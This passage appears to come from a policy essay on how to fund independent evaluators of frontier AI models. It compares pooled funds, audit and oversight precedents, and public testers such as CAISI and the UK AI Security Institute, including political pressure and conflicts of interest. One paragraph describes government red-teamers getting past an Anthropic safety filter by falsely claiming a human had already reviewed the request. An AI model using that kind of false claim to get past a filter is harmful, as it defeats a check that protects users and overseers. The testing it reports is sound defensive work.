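The voluntary fund would be much quicker to set up, and its fee would be easy to calculate. But capital spending is an odd measure of how much review a developer needs. A company that builds its own data centres would pay a lot, while one that rents them could pay little even if its model were equally dangerous.

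The proposal would give assessors a channel for reporting attempts to interfere with them and would penalize companies that retaliate, a protection that is easy to overlook when designing a funding scheme. Its weakness is that the first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, which would then probably have a say in who runs the non-profit and how it defines a qualified assessor.

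### Institutions that already separate payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several existing bodies, none of which is a complete model. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, gets its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers. A company that doesn't pay faces legal action, and the SEC oversees the board's budget. The levy pays for the inspectors, but each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The board is therefore a good precedent for collecting money and checking quality, but not for assigning reviewers.

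Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other financial firm to undergo, and pay for, a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". Sometimes the regulator appoints the expert, which gives the same separation that a pooled fund is meant to achieve, but sometimes the firm does, which brings back some of the original conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues point out that such a review happens after something has worried the regulator. It would therefore suit investigating an escaped AI agent better than routine testing before release. It also needs a regulator with the power to order it, which AI evaluation mostly lacks.

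The Health Effects Institute studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Each funder can cite the other's support when someone accuses the institute of bias. However, a study of how exhaust fumes affect lungs rarely determines whether a company may sell a particular car next month, so no single manufacturer has as much at stake in it as an AI developer has in an evaluation of its new model.

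Meta's Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a company set up by the trust administers the Board. That company, rather than Meta, holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement.

The Board has used the freedom these protections give it to criticise Meta in public, but they protect only money that Meta has already handed over. *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (Paul and Wang, 2025) lists commitments of $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, followed by at least $35 million a year through 2027. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced a "top-up" to keep it running through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional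 Funding*. The top-up was $13 million, little more than a third of one year's funding at the earlier rate, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

Carozza thanked Meta for its leadership, but Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Staff were expecting more layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases. The two sides were still negotiating, and the trust might create a new body to work for other platforms.

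A company can therefore weaken a reviewer it doesn't control by giving it less money and less to review. AI developers could very easily limit what a pooled fund's evaluators review by offering them only their less interesting models. Meta also kept some influence over the Board's remit. Under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019), which the trustees have since amended, nobody could change the Board's charter without the consent of Facebook, which had set up the trust.

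### Public evaluators

A government can also test models itself, so that a developer doesn't choose its evaluator and can't switch to a more lenient one if it dislikes a report. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Department of Commerce, do this at public expense.

CAISI has a small budget and staff. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. METR attracted commitments of about seven times that amount in six months. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman whose bill would make CAISI permanent, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year, though the bill offers $20 million. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its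 staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Neither institute can force developers to provide access to their models, but voluntary cooperation can produce impressive results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes early versions of its safeguards, models without safeguards, internal documents, and direct access to its filters' scores. The government testers found they could get past one filter by falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the request. They also developed a way to disguise harmful conversations, and Anthropic responded by rebuilding the safeguard's whole structure because a patch would have fixed only that one trick.

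This is Anthropic's own account, but companies don't usually invent flaws in their products. It shows how much the institutes can find with good access, and how much they could lose if a developer gave them less. A public evaluator depends on developers for access much as METR does. It may be somewhat safer, since a company will hesitate to shut out a government that could regulate it or buy from it.

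Public evaluators also recruit from the companies they test. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the office needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays would bring in fresh knowledge, but an engineer who plans to return to industry in 18 months will be testing the models of her most likely employers, and a public salary doesn't remove that conflict.

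Companies hired as contractors can have conflicts of interest too, so an official who relies on one has to ask who its other customers are. The US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, to run some voluntary tests. Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement in which the government helps create the tests and independent companies run them.

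### Political pressure

Governments have their own interests in what a test finds. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where he had worked. A director who has just left Anthropic has a tie to the company that needs managing, and recusal works poorly for the person in charge. But Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily tell whether such a decision is meant to prevent a conflict of interest or to settle a political grudge.

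Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer also describes a decision to impose export controls on two of Anthropic's models, in which CAISI's tests seem to have mattered less than a contest among people with influence over the president.

By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center had no permanent leader. None of these reports says that anyone told the staff to change a finding. Still, a tester who has watched one director lose his job within a week, and whose work will stay secret anyway,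 has a strong reason to avoid annoying the White House. The office now looks much less independent, even though it has taken no money from developers.

The British institute seems to have had an easier time. Its closeness to the government has mostly given it influence, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But the government also wants people to use AI. When ministers announced new money for the institute's research in February 2026, one of them called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". A government hoping for productivity gains will welcome a reassuring test result more than an alarming one.

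### Developers' money in the Alignment Project

That new money came partly from developers. The institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, gives grants of up to £1 million, and occasionally more, for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at over £27 million, of which OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, or about a fifth. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic also back it. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Security World Market's *AI Security Institute joins forces to safeguard AI development*.

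OpenAI's contribution pays for outside research, and nothing suggests that any of it funds the institute's tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The institute also has many other backers, including public agencies and charities. But it now has something to lose if it upsets OpenAI. The contribution, £5.6 million at the exchange rate of the time, is very roughly an eighth of what the institute appears to spend in a year. Under a strict reading of Apollo Research's rule on grants, the institute would have had to refuse it.

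Some of the Alignment Project's advisers also have ties to AI developers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies one of them, Zico Kolter, as a member of OpenAI's board. The government's announcement and the UK AI Security Institute's page on its advisers both describe him only as a professor and department head at Carnegie Mellon University. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, and both pages list that affiliation. Kolter's board seat is public knowledge, and he is a distinguished researcher whom any such fund would want. But the institute could easily add "and board member of OpenAI" to his description, and it has more reason to do so now that OpenAI is one of the fund's larger donors.

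The simplest fix would be to separate the research fund from the people who test models, perhaps by moving it to another agency. Developers could then support alignment research without giving the testers a reason to favor them.

### Objections to a pooled fund

Developers would be tempted to influence an administrator that distributed all their payments to evaluators. A developer now has to win over its evaluators one at a time, but a captured administrator could assign every review to lenient evaluators. The administrator would also depend on the industry's fees. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992, and an agency funded this way could come to see the companies as its customers.

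The best reply is that the administrator depends on a fee no company can withhold. If the law fixes the fee and a public body approves the budget, a developer that objects to a report still has to pay next year. Fixed terms, published reasons for each assignment and a reserve for repeat tests make capture harder to achieve and easier to spot. This arrangement offers less protection against politicians, who can change the law. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the designation body from political shifts, and note that private non-profits run some successful accreditation schemes. After CAISI's experience in 2026, that looks like good advice, although a non-profit would still need a law behind it to collect the fee.

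Delay is a more practical worry. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average gap of about two months between a leading developer's models. If evaluators take two weeks to prepare bids, the committee takes two weeks to choose, the developer gets a week to object and the tests last a month, the next model will be nearly ready before the report on the current one comes out. The committee could avoid most of this delay by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year at a time and letting it test each model as it arrives. The committee, not the developer, would still decide the evaluator's next assignment.

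A committee might also choose evaluators who lack the right expertise, whereas a developer choosing its own evaluators at least knows what its model can do. Kalkar and colleagues would approve evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so a specialist in AI tutors couldn't automatically test for hacking. They would also let several organisations bid together. The committee still has to know enough to tell a good plan from one that is only well presented. Developers may advise it on what to ask for, and one of them could recommend a requirement that only its usual contractor meets, such as experience with the developer's internal tools. Publishing that advice would give rival bidders a chance to complain.

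No method of assigning experts can fix a shortage of them, but pooled money may help to train more. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private companies spend too little on difficult tests because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a new test would cost $3 million to build and be worth a total of $10 million to its users, but its maker could collect only $2 million of that. The maker would lose $1 million, so it wouldn't build the test. A fund that represented all the users could pay for it. The design by Kalkar and colleagues sets aside grants for shared methods and newcomers.

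Even a fund that works well may be unsuitable for some reviews. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues favour a larger role for public bodies in designing tests that need classified information or concern the most serious risks, and see more room for private groups where flexibility and repetition matter (*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*). A government institute could therefore handle the classified parts of a test for biological weapons while a fund assigned the rest. Using both would also keep a captured administrator or an angry president from controlling all the evidence.

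None of these arrangements stops members from leaving a voluntary fund. Suppose five developers each contribute $20 million a year, and one withdraws after the fund's evaluators publish a damaging report on it. The fund loses a fifth of its income, and the other four start to wonder why they are paying to expose their own faults while a rival keeps its faults private. Because the evaluators can foresee this, they have a reason to be lenient with whichever member seems most likely to leave.

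Developers could reduce the risk by paying for several years in advance and agreeing to a long notice period, during which a departing member would still have to allow reviews. Meta's trust shows that paying in advance secures funding for a time but doesn't guarantee it afterwards. Insurers might help by charging less to developers that remain members, as Tech Policy Press suggests, though it concedes that insurers would struggle to price such unfamiliar risks.

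It may still be worth starting with a voluntary fund. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association, which became the first of the TÜV bodies that now inspect cars and medical devices. A voluntary fund could similarly show how long assignments take and which rules developers try to get around, giving lawmakers a model to copy. Illinois may be a good place to make the change. Its new law has developers hire their auditors but, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, requires those auditors to be "financially independent" of them. A developer could try to satisfy both requirements by paying into a fund and accepting the auditor it sends, if the state agreed that this counted as hiring one.
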